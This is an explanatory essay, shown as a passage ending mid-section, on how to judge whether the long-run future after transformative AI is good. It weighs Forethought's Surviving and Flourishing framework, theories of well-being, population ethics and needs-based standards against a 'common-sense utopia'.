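# How to judge whether the long-run future after transformative AI is a good one

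## The question and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much of the writing about it concerns how to survive it. In a smaller literature, philosophers, economists, psychologists and people who run AI companies discuss what would make the long-run future good if humanity does survive. They disagree about how to judge such a future. Some add up all the value it contains. Others look at whether people have what they need, what they are able to do and be, how they fare on several measured dimensions, whether life keeps a purpose, or whether society can still correct its own mistakes. Several of these positions rely on a psychological theory of what motivates people, and much of the dispute is over whether such a theory can support them.

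### What would change

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares AI with the industrial revolution, which "fundamentally reshaped every economic and social issue". The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He considers the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, closer to the evolution of *Homo sapiens* than to the steam engine. Nobody can check these comparisons in advance. Judging the future depends mostly on three more specific assumptions.

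One idea is that scarcity largely ends. Machines that can do research and design, and physical labour through robots, would make most goods very cheap. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects companies to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", so that society would have to rethink how it measures quality of life. GDP adds up goods and services at their market prices, so if prices collapse, the total can fall while people have more of nearly everything. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but the correction becomes less reliable once much of what people use costs almost nothing. Some things stay scarce however rich the world is, such as a house on a particular hillside, first place in a race, and political power.

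Human work also becomes mostly or entirely unnecessary. Some philosophers call the extreme case a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and they give people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing". Their plan also includes an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. They do not explain why people would keep deciding what is worth doing if machines became better at that too.

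The remaining assumption, that minds will change, would probably take longest to come true. Engineers might build digital beings with experiences of their own, and people might alter their own brains. Experts disagree widely about how near this is. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many of his fellow researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says flatly that AIs do not feel, experience or suffer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil welcomes the merging of brains with machines, but the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you". In an ordinary social forecast, only people's circumstances change. If people change too, a standard based on what humans happen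 to enjoy or need may no longer apply.

### What the heads of AI companies hope for

Amodei's hopes are the most concrete. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models, opens by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth, create abundance and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". In a clip that *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) transcribed in November, he says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and a number of doctors called that timeline impossible. Who is right about the date hardly matters here. Amodei described his hopes at greater length in *Machines of Loving Grace*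 (2024), and he lists the fields it covered in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026): biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes more about people's lives than about diseases. He pictures "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", with most people living more meaningful lives than most can today and everyone able to have an excellent one. He adds that none of this is guaranteed, since a few companies could end up holding the power that superintelligence brings. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, cites similar remarks that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk made in interviews. The benefits MacAskill picks out from the four men's statements include cures, better mental health, prosperity and very good education.

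If transformative AI cured diseases such as cancer and made people much wealthier, the world would be better in those respects. But health and wealth are valuable largely for what people do with them. The political philosopher John Rawls called such things primary goods, meaning things that rational people want whatever else they want. Because these goods serve almost any aim, we learn very little about a society's aims from knowing that it has them. A rich and healthy population could spend centuries on scholarship and friendship, in front of screens, or under a government that nobody can remove, and its disease and income figures might be the same in each case.

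Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) adds a historical argument. It points out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank, and that often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. The essay attributes these practices to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources. Incomes have now risen enormously, but over the same period farming has come to keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. Forethought thinks this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being.

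Parts of this are open to challenge. Slaveholders had an economic motive as well as a belief, and a reader who gives animals little weight will reject the last sum. An optimist can also reply that abundance removes the motive for many wrongs: if meat grown without animals became cheaper than conventional meat, factory farms could close without anyone changing their mind. That reply works where people did wrong to get something they can now get another way. It is much weaker where the abundance depends on the doubtful practice, as it would if digital beings with interests of their own supplied the labour. Many moral complaints are also not about resources. Someone who believes that most of humanity follows the wrong faith has no reason to be reassured by a cure for Alzheimer's. Altman raises this difficulty about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on the right goals, when he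 asks "Aligned to whose values?" and "What if different parts of humanity disagree?" in remarks collected by Fortune.

### Wanting, being good for someone, and happening

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing what people want with what is good for them or with what will happen. The three are easy to tell apart in a small case. A smoker wants a cigarette, it is bad for him, and whether he smokes one tonight depends on whether the shop is open.

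These distinctions are easy to blur when discussing whole societies. Kurzweil tells Fortune that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers", that human thinking will expand exponentially, and that "it's who we are". He is making a claim about what drives people, a claim about what makes their lives worthwhile, and a forecast. Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others. Even if people have always explored, it would not follow that exploring is good for them, let alone that machines will leave them a frontier to explore.

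Altman and Pachocki also move quickly between three kinds of claim: full automation is not what "we want", it would be "unfulfilling", and people's role "will be" to decide what is worth doing. All three may be true, but each needs its own kind of support. Surveys and observed choices are evidence of what people want. A claim about fulfilment needs some account of what makes a life go well. The forecast depends on economics and politics, and MacAskill is pessimistic about these. He argues in his Forethought essay that without a positive vision, society gets whatever emerges from markets and geopolitics, with little reason to think it will be anywhere near as good as it could be.

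### Three theories of well-being

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. In *Our principles*, Altman hopes that AI will help everyone to "achieve their goals, learn more, be happier and more fulfilled". Achieving goals, knowing more and feeling better are different things, and each matches one of the three standard philosophical theories of well-being, which Forethought describes.

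*Hedonism* is the view that how well a life goes depends only on conscious experience, with good experiences making it better and bad ones making it worse. On this view, a toothache is bad for someone because it hurts, and the harm ends when the pain stops. Hedonism is appealing because it is odd to call something bad for a person who never feels any difference. The usual objection is the case of a man whose friends all secretly despise him but hide it perfectly. His experiences are the same as they would be if his friends liked him, so a hedonist has to say that his life is going equally well.

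*Preference satisfaction* is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. For example, a woman sells her house and wants the new owners to keep the old pear tree. They keep it, but she never finds out. On this theory her life has gone very slightly better, while a hedonist would say it has gone no better. Much of the theory's appeal is that each person decides what is good for them. Forethought adds "in some sense" to its definition, with good reason, because people sometimes want things by mistake. Someone may want to drink from a glass without knowing that it holds cleaning fluid. Many defenders therefore count only what a person would want if well informed, but then someone else may be deciding what is good for that person.

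On the *objective list* view, some things are good for people in themselves. Forethought gives knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty as examples, and its version of the theory counts these alongside experience. If a man spends a miserable night in a hospital corridor because his friend is ill, on this view the friendship still makes his life better, beyond any pleasure he gets from it. It is hard to say who decides what goes on the list, and why someone who cares nothing for beauty is worse off without it.

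Today a government or a charity can mostly ignore the dispute, because money, education and health help people on all three theories, and people tend to feel good when they get what they say they want. Forethought calls this a contingent fact about the present world, and it may not hold for designed minds.

People also disagree about whether to judge someone's situation by their wants, needs or capabilities. Suppose a man with type 1 diabetes is at a weekend wedding and *wants* to forget about his injections and enjoy himself. He *needs* insulin, because without it he will come to serious harm whatever he wants. He has the *capability* to stay healthy if he has a real opportunity to do so, meaning that a pharmacy stocks insulin, he can afford it and he knows how to use it. (Actually being healthy is a *functioning*, something a person does or is.) If he leaves his insulin in the car all weekend,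 he gets what he wants and goes without what he needs, but he has the capability throughout. Someone who judges by wants will see nothing wrong, while someone who judges by needs will see a serious problem. Someone who judges by capabilities will check that the opportunity was real and, if it was, will mostly leave the choice to him.

### The common-sense utopia

Standards for judging the future are easier to compare when applied to the same example. Forethought describes an imagined future that serves well for this, which it calls the common-sense utopia. At any time a hundred billion people are alive, roughly twelve times today's population, and they live on Earth or beyond it as they choose. All of them are wonderfully happy. They are free from unnecessary suffering, may do almost anything that does not harm others, and can choose among many different groups and cultures to belong to.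 Science and technology keep advancing without endangering the world. People bargain and collaborate instead of going to war. They have stopped and reversed the destruction of the environment, so Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and any non-biological beings suffer very little.

This is much more than the company leaders promise. It has no poverty, war or cruelty to animals, so a framework that rates it poorly must do so for other reasons. Forethought pairs it with a view it calls easygoing liberalism, on which the important thing is that people get to live the lives they want. On that view, abundance and freedom are more or less enough, and the common-sense utopia is at least a mostly-great future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Forethought doubts this, because it thinks such a world could have flaws that its contented inhabitants would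 never notice and that leave it far short of a near-best future.

The description omits who governs, whether anyone can replace them, how people fill their days, and whether any of what they do is necessary. Digital beings in this world hardly suffer, but people might still own them. The happiness might come from friendships and achievements, or from engineered preferences. Forethought raises the possibility that future people will adjust their own preferences, and their children's, until they are satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". It also suggests that even a broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural.

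MacAskill observes in his Forethought essay that the utopias of earlier writers, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian now. This is one reason he would rather aim for a viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future without having settled what that future is. *No Easy Eutopia* adds that goods just within reach seem to promise nearly everything, but people's expectations reset once they have them. If this is right, a reader's warm first reaction to the common-sense utopia is weak evidence that it is close to the best future available. It can still serve as a test case without being anyone's goal. The following sections use each framework to judge this same future, including its gaps.

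## Scoring futures by the total value they contain

Scoring futures by their total value requires a zero point, a unit and a rule for adding up value. Forethought proposed all three in a series of essays in August 2025. In the first, *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who care about the long-run future have concentrated on preventing extinction and similar disasters and neglected how good the future will be if humanity avoids them. One of the two essays he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, a Forethought researcher, is *No Easy Eutopia*, the source of the common-sense utopia.

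### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two numbers. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a disaster that leaves the future almost worthless. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be on average if humanity does get through, as a percentage of a best feasible future. A Flourishing score of 10% could mean that the future is certain to be a tenth as good as it could be. It could also mean a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future and nothing of value otherwise. Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected value of the whole future. (In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which derives the formula, the authors leave out disasters in later centuries because they assume that nobody can affect those now.)

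In MacAskill's example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing the whole risk of disaster would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation reached a best feasible future would instead raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk of disaster.

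The general formula for the ratio, with S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, is

[S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

which here is 4 ÷ 1/9. The ratio changes enormously as either number approaches 0 or 1. With Surviving at 65% and Flourishing at 50% it is only 1.9, and with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. Forethought regards that whole range as reasonable and puts its own estimate at around 100. The direction of the argument is therefore much safer than any particular figure. It holds whenever Surviving is the higher of the two numbers.

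"Surviving" here means avoiding any disaster that fixes the value of the future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, so humans could stay alive and still fail to survive in this sense. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill explained that the 20% risk was an illustration, that his own estimate was a little lower, and that the risk included every way of locking in a nearly worthless future, including extinction.

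Forethought's *Supplement* also gives a less obvious reason to favour Flourishing, which is that a world in need of rescue is probably already going badly. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, Flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%, as in MacAskill's example. If you learn that you have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that you live in the badly run world, because most catastrophes would happen there. The future you saved therefore has an expected Flourishing of only 1.9%. The *Supplement* also mentions a consideration on the other side. If a given amount of computing can support far more capable AI than people now think, then AI is more dangerous, but the best achievable future is also better.

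Working on Flourishing is not necessarily 36 or 100 times as useful as working on survival. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Based on the US government's figure for what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, Americans would in principle pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, and there is no comparable demand for putting distant galaxies to good use. But Forethought thinks that if the case for Flourishing fails, it will be because people can't make progress on it. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rights for digital beings and laws for outer space require governments to agree, often against the interests of people alive today. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

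### What the percentages measure

Scoring a future as a percentage of the best feasible future requires a unit of value, and nobody can count happiness or beauty across galaxies. Forethought uses a method from economics that defines value through gambles. Extinction has value 0 and a best feasible future has value 1. The value of another future is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is as good as a lottery that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. For example, a future has value 0.3 if it is as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, and a near-best future has a value of at least 0.9.

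This works only for moral views that meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for individual preferences. Any two prospects must be comparable. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not change which is better. Someone who thinks that a world of monks and a world of artists cannot be ranked will not get a number from this procedure. MacAskill acknowledges that comparability is a substantial assumption.

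*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username) asks readers to choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their own intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken. Under the definition, anyone who says that the utopia has less than a tenth of the achievable value must consider the gamble better, though they need not think anyone should take it. As MacAskill notes in the series, one can hope for an outcome and still think it very wrong to run that risk with other people's lives.

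Both ends of the scale are somewhat imprecise. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* pointed out that humanity could die out in agony next year or after a billion pleasant years, and that these cannot both be worth zero. The authors agreed that they should at least have written "near-term extinction". Another question in the same discussion was whether much of the value lies in the best 0.01% of futures. If it does, 1 is not the maximum, because a few futures could be worth 50 or 1,000, and Flourishing could average more than 100%.

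### Five factors multiplied together

To explain why Flourishing might be as low as 10%, Forethought lists more than a dozen issues on which a rich and peaceful society could go badly wrong without noticing, including how many people there should be, how much suffering to tolerate, who gets the resources of space, and how to treat digital minds. It then suggests that the value of the future may depend on multiplying together how well society does on each issue, so that one serious failure ruins the total however well everything else goes.

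In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the product averages 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The series includes a set of six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, that average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021.

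The essay gives 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future with five factors. This is the 99.9th percentile, but the essay's definition calls for the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. Correcting the error strengthens the essay's argument, because it makes mostly-great futures rarer. About 1.5% of futures in the model reach half of 0.48, but only about 0.6% reach half of 0.64.

The rarity depends heavily on the assumptions that the factors are independent and that they multiply. The table relaxes one assumption at a time and keeps everything else the same.

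| How the five factors combine | Average value | Best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all rising and falling together | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

The factors are unlikely to be independent. A society with honest debate and good institutions would probably do better than average on most of these issues, and a fanatical dictatorship would do worse. Moorhouse accepts this, and points out in the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor. He treats this as one way to help.

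The assumption that the factors multiply matters even more, and it is supported mostly by analogy. Forethought observes that personal wealth is distributed roughly as if many factors multiplied to produce it. It also describes someone whose life is going well except for severe chronic pain, and suggests that this person's well-being may be closer to a typical person's than to that of the people with the best lives. That is plausible, but showing that one serious problem can greatly reduce well-being does not show that friendship and achievement are worth almost nothing to a person in pain, which is what multiplying by a number near zero would mean. If a factor could never fall below 0.5, a complete failure on it would only halve the total. The case for multiplying is stronger for some factors than for others. A galaxy full of machines that feel nothing plausibly has no well-being in it, however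 many machines there are. Most of us would find a world of happy people who are all rather alike disappointing, but still worth a great deal.

The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since a product of positive numbers is always positive. The *Supplement* assumes that Flourishing is above zero on average. A reader who expects a large future to contain vast suffering should reject that assumption, and under the formula would then have no reason to want Surviving to increase.

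The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same forum discussion. If value is as fragile as the model implies, fixing one factor will leave many others wrong, and the future will still fail. Raising its value from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth is a tenfold improvement and still almost nothing. Shulman thinks there is much more to gain in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get things right systematically. He therefore thinks it is more important to prevent something like a permanent and whimsical dictatorship from derailing such a world.

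MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He agrees if there are a hundred, but if there are only five, a society might already have four right, and someone could make the difference on the last or improve all five together. He also accepts that more is at stake in worlds where people converge on the right values. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the argument for working on Flourishing, which is strongest if value is somewhat fragile and weaker if value is very fragile.

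### Fussy and easygoing moral views

*No Easy Eutopia* also goes through the possible moral views, without relying on the toy model, and finds nearly all of them *fussy*. Forethought calls a view fussy if only a narrow range of futures come close to the best by its standards, and *easygoing* if a wide range do. As a rough test, a view is fussy if mostly-great futures have less than a 1% chance of coming about when humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

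The paper starts with *linear* views, on which twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all the galaxies would not be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than others. The paper quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. It also cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what very different minds could experience, but the paper adds that uncertainty about how far the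 extremes go is enough to make the expected gap in value large.

Many people find linear views fanatical, because on these views a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The natural response is to put an upper limit on value, so that each further galaxy adds less than the last. This changes very little if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably vast and full of other civilisations, so everything humanity does is a tiny addition to the total. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, which makes the view linear in practice and therefore fussy.

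An easygoing view must limit the value of the *difference* humanity makes, and that limit must be low enough to reach. Even then, the authors argue, whether the view is easygoing depends on how it combines good things with bad ones.

Someone might count goods and bads separately, each with its own limit, and then subtract the bads from the goods. Suppose the common-sense utopia, which occupies one star system, already gets halfway to the limit on goods, and one star system of equally intense bads gets halfway to the limit on bads. If civilisation then spreads to all 10^22 stars within reach and puts one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad use, the goods come very close to their limit of 1. The bads fill the equivalent of one star system and take away at least 0.5. The total is below 0.5, so this future is not mostly great, even though all but one part in 10^22 of it is good.

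The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the limit to the result. These are the only plausible views the paper finds that can be easygoing. It objects that very small changes can then greatly alter how good a future is. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel some larger number of happy galaxies, the total is zero, as bad as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make the same future mostly great. The paper also objects that if there is no limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future may outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, making extinction look attractive. Such views can also rank one option above a second even when the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value in the universe.

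These are real problems, but fussy views have problems that are about as bad. A reader could take the one-in-10^22 result as a reason to reject separate counting, and the 0.001% lottery as a reason to reject linear views. On the lottery, Forethought replies that someone can hold a linear view about which outcomes are better and also accept a rule against taking such gambles, but it concedes that rating a tiny chance so highly still seems intuitively wrong. Every view it surveys has an unappealing consequence, and it leaves readers to decide which one to accept.

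### How many people, and how well off

Which of two futures scores higher can depend on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. If one future has 100 billion people, each with a lifetime well-being of 10, and another has 10 trillion people at 1 each, the second has ten times the total well-being but a tenth of the average.

On the *total view*, which adds up well-being, the smaller population scores 1 trillion and the larger one 10 trillion, so the larger is ten times better. On a *critical-level view*, the value of a life is its well-being minus some threshold. If the threshold is 2, the smaller population scores 800 billion and the larger one minus 10 trillion, so it would have been better if those 10 trillion people had never existed. On a *variable-value view*, the score depends on both the total and the average. A simple version multiplies average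 well-being by a function of population size that levels off. If the function has levelled off by 100 billion people, the smaller population is nearly ten times better.

A mistake could go unnoticed in either population, because the 100 billion are happy and people who never exist cannot object. This is Forethought's best example of an invisible flaw, since adding more people need not make anyone already there better off. We also can't wait for a theory without drawbacks, because philosophers have proved impossibility theorems showing that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a handful of conditions that each seem obvious.

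In a discussion that MacAskill and finm had started, the commenter OscarD proposed a variable-value view as an easygoing alternative. It avoids the tipping problem, because adding one happy star system to a universe of others barely changes either the average or the effect of size. MacAskill agreed that it does, and traced the idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. He objected that the view has to be about the difference humanity makes, since otherwise it too is linear in practice. He also objected that it makes the value of one region depend on what is happening in faraway ones, and that near-term extinction probably looks very good on this view. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and said he leaned towards the total view anyway.

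### Will anyone steer towards the target?

People often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people have built a great many aeroplanes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether future people might reach a mostly-great future deliberately, even if they would almost never get there by accident.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to share the right values and act on them. People today agree about primary goods such as health and wealth, but that agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of them. People's moral views may also be close now only because they have done very little moral reflection, and may end up far apart after much more of it.

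Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might ask them only how to pursue the values they already have. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that nobody wants to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people would reach the same conclusions after reflection. To want the same future, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best. The authors do not expect wealth to solve this. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

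They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia across the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians want to fill the universe with happy beings. If the majority takes this galaxy and the minority takes all the others, both groups get nearly everything they want. Trade works much less well between two groups that both want every galaxy for different purposes. It also fails if a few people hold all the power, since those few may not include anyone with the right values, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. Bargaining also lets a group threaten to create whatever another group most hates. If bads weigh heavily in the total, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

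The essay concludes that wide convergence is unlikely and that the most promising route is for some people to converge on good values and trade with the rest, but it does not claim that this route makes a mostly-great future likely. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had put Flourishing at under 1%. Some of the essay's arguments moved him close to 10%, and after examining them more closely he settled on 5% to 10%. These estimates are one well-informed person's judgements and are not based on a calculation. His estimate rose at least fivefold as he thought through the arguments, which shows how loosely they constrain the answer.

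### Wonderful futures with low scores

A future less than 10% as good as the best one need not be bleak. It could have no disease, war or cruelty and still score 0.0001, because the top of the scale is the best thing that could happen across billions of galaxies. MacAskill says the future could be truly wonderful compared with today's world and still fall radically short of the best.

In April 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to put questions to Moorhouse as part of a week on the series. Moorhouse conceded there that scoring futures as fractions of the best one can make a low-scoring future seem hollow, but called that impression a mistake, because the joy and discovery in such a future would be real and could far exceed everything good that humanity has achieved so far. This is right, so a low score should always be accompanied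 by a comparison of that future with the present.

Another reader asked why anyone should aim at a target that the authors expect humanity to miss. He preferred to picture society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. The sensible thing would then be to improve the ship so that it keeps reaching better waters, even if it never reaches the best.

Moorhouse agreed that the plan most likely to produce a great future might be a terrible one, such as handing all power to one group and hoping that it chooses well. But he defended aiming at great futures as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, and added that the action with the highest expected value is not always the right one. He also hoped that the two approaches would mostly lead to the same recommendations, because concentrated power looks bad under both.

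Making the near future safer and keeping the best long-run futures possible will sometimes require different choices. Suppose the great powers could permanently divide up the solar system next year. Doing so might prevent a war and make the next century safer, but it might also rule out every better arrangement. Someone focused on safety would be inclined to sign such a treaty, while someone focused on the best futures would want it to expire. MacAskill does not ask anyone to commit to a blueprint. He aims for viatopia, a state in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

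### The verdict on the common-sense utopia

On a linear view, the common-sense utopia scores extremely low. Forethought assumes it stays within the solar system, so it achieves far less than the one 20-billionth of the possible value that an ideal Milky Way would. If such a society became permanent, it would meet the *Supplement*'s definition of failing to survive, because its value would be within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A hundred billion happy and free people at peace would then count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who finds that absurd has a good reason to doubt either the linear view or the definition.

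The same society is mostly great on an easygoing view that sets a low limit on value. In an illustration, Forethought scores the society 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Someone who found the three views equally plausible might average the scores and get 0.533, which is just above the threshold for a mostly-great future.

The authors do not trust that average, which treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view only because each scale runs from 0 to 1. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to cut the unbounded view's weight in decisions about things of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been, which makes no sense. Under the methods the authors find more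 plausible, the unbounded view has more influence when the choice is between good futures, and the utopia's score falls. But those methods give conflicting answers about which risks are worth taking, and the authors draw no strong conclusions from any of them.

These views score the utopia differently, mostly because they disagree about its size, but on almost all of them it would be enormously better than the present. It is still unclear whether people there own digital beings or have engineered their own contentment. Either could lower the score further, by an amount that depends on whether the effects of flaws multiply. The utopia's size would matter much less if its inhabitants left the rest of the universe to people with other plans for it.

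## Judging a future by whether needs are met

On a linear view, the common-sense utopia gets almost no credit because it is so small. Someone who judges futures by needs asks whether anyone there lacks something they need, regardless of the society's size. Philosophers and social policy researchers developed this standard to think about poverty, health care and climate change, so it is most useful where people have unmet needs. Transformative AI might produce a society in which everyone's needs are met, and it is much less clear how the standard would help us judge that society.

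### What counts as a need

The philosopher David Wiggins calls a need *instrumental* if it depends on a purpose, which could be almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* mentions a Ferrari that needs new leather seats and terrorists who need bomb-making equipment, and neither need gives anyone a reason to help. A *categorical* need is something a person must have to avoid being harmed. Wiggins argues that avoiding harm is part of what the word "need" means in this sense.

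How much a categorical need matters depends on how bad the harm would be and whether it could be avoided some other way. Wiggins calls a need *vital* only when the harm is grave and the need is both *entrenched* (unlikely to go away) and barely *substitutable* (little else would do instead). A woman whose kidneys have failed has a vital need for dialysis, at least until she gets a transplant. A man who drives to work because there is no bus would be badly off without his car, but a bus route would serve him just as well.

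This analysis does not produce a list of needs, but Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to derive one in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), and Gough restates their argument in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (2014). They count people as seriously harmed when something leaves them basically unable to pursue the kind of life they think good, whichever kind that happens to be. A monk and a stockbroker want very different lives, but each has to act, usually with other people, to get the life he wants. To act, he must be alive, reasonably healthy, and able to form an aim, work out how to achieve it, and try. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy.

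Doyal and Gough set a fairly low standard for autonomy. A person has it if they are mentally well enough to make decisions, understand what their culture expects of them, and have some opportunity to take part in activities central to every society, such as work and raising children. They also describe a higher level, *critical autonomy*, which is the capacity to question the rules of one's own culture, work with others to change them and, if necessary, leave. It requires some political freedom.

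A government can't work out what to provide from health and autonomy alone, so Doyal and Gough add eleven *intermediate needs*, which contribute to one or the other in every culture. Nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe environment, health care, and safe birth control and childbearing mostly serve health. Close relationships, security in childhood, physical security, economic security and education mostly serve autonomy. More of one does not make up for a lack of another. Extra schooling, for example, does not help a starving person. Each need also has a threshold beyond which more does no further good, and an excess can be harmful, as with vitamin A.

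Gough rejects Maslow's hierarchy of needs because it is a theory of what drives people, and people often pursue things that harm them.

### Satisfiers, and the case of an AI companion

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and his colleagues Elizalde and Hopenhayn had already published a different list, in Spanish, in 1986. *Development and Human Needs* names their nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. They put subsistence first and refuse to rank the rest. They claim that these needs are the same in all cultures and periods, but that the *satisfiers* change. Satisfiers are whatever a society uses to meet a need, including institutions, habits and relationships. For example, food is a satisfier of the need for subsistence, and schooling of the need for understanding.

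Some satisfiers work much better than others, and Max-Neef and colleagues sort them into five types.

| Type of satisfier | What it does | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | Ruins the chance of meeting the need it is meant for, and damages other needs too | An arms race, for protection |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense that the need is met | Status symbols, for identity |
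| Inhibiting satisfier | Oversatisfies one need and so holds back others | An overprotective family, for protection |
| Singular satisfier | Meets one need and leaves the others as they were | Gifts, for affection |
| Synergic satisfier | Meets one need and helps to meet others | Breastfeeding, for subsistence |

The scheme is older than AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, but is easy to apply to them. Suppose a 75-year-old widower talks to one every evening. For affection, Max-Neef and colleagues list satisfiers such as friendships, expressing emotions, sharing, taking care of someone, and having a private place to be together. The companion gives him privacy and a chance to express his feelings. He can't take care of it unless it has interests, and experts disagree about whether any AI does.

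The companion's type of satisfier depends on the rest of his life. If he would otherwise spend the evening alone and nothing else changes, it is a singular satisfier, like a gift. If the conversations give him the confidence to ring his sister and join a choir, it is synergic, because it also helps with participation and identity. If he stops seeing his neighbours because the companion is so much easier to talk to, it is inhibiting. It could even be a destroyer, but according to Max-Neef and colleagues destroyers are always imposed on people, so an example would be a care home that gave every resident a companion and then ended family visits.

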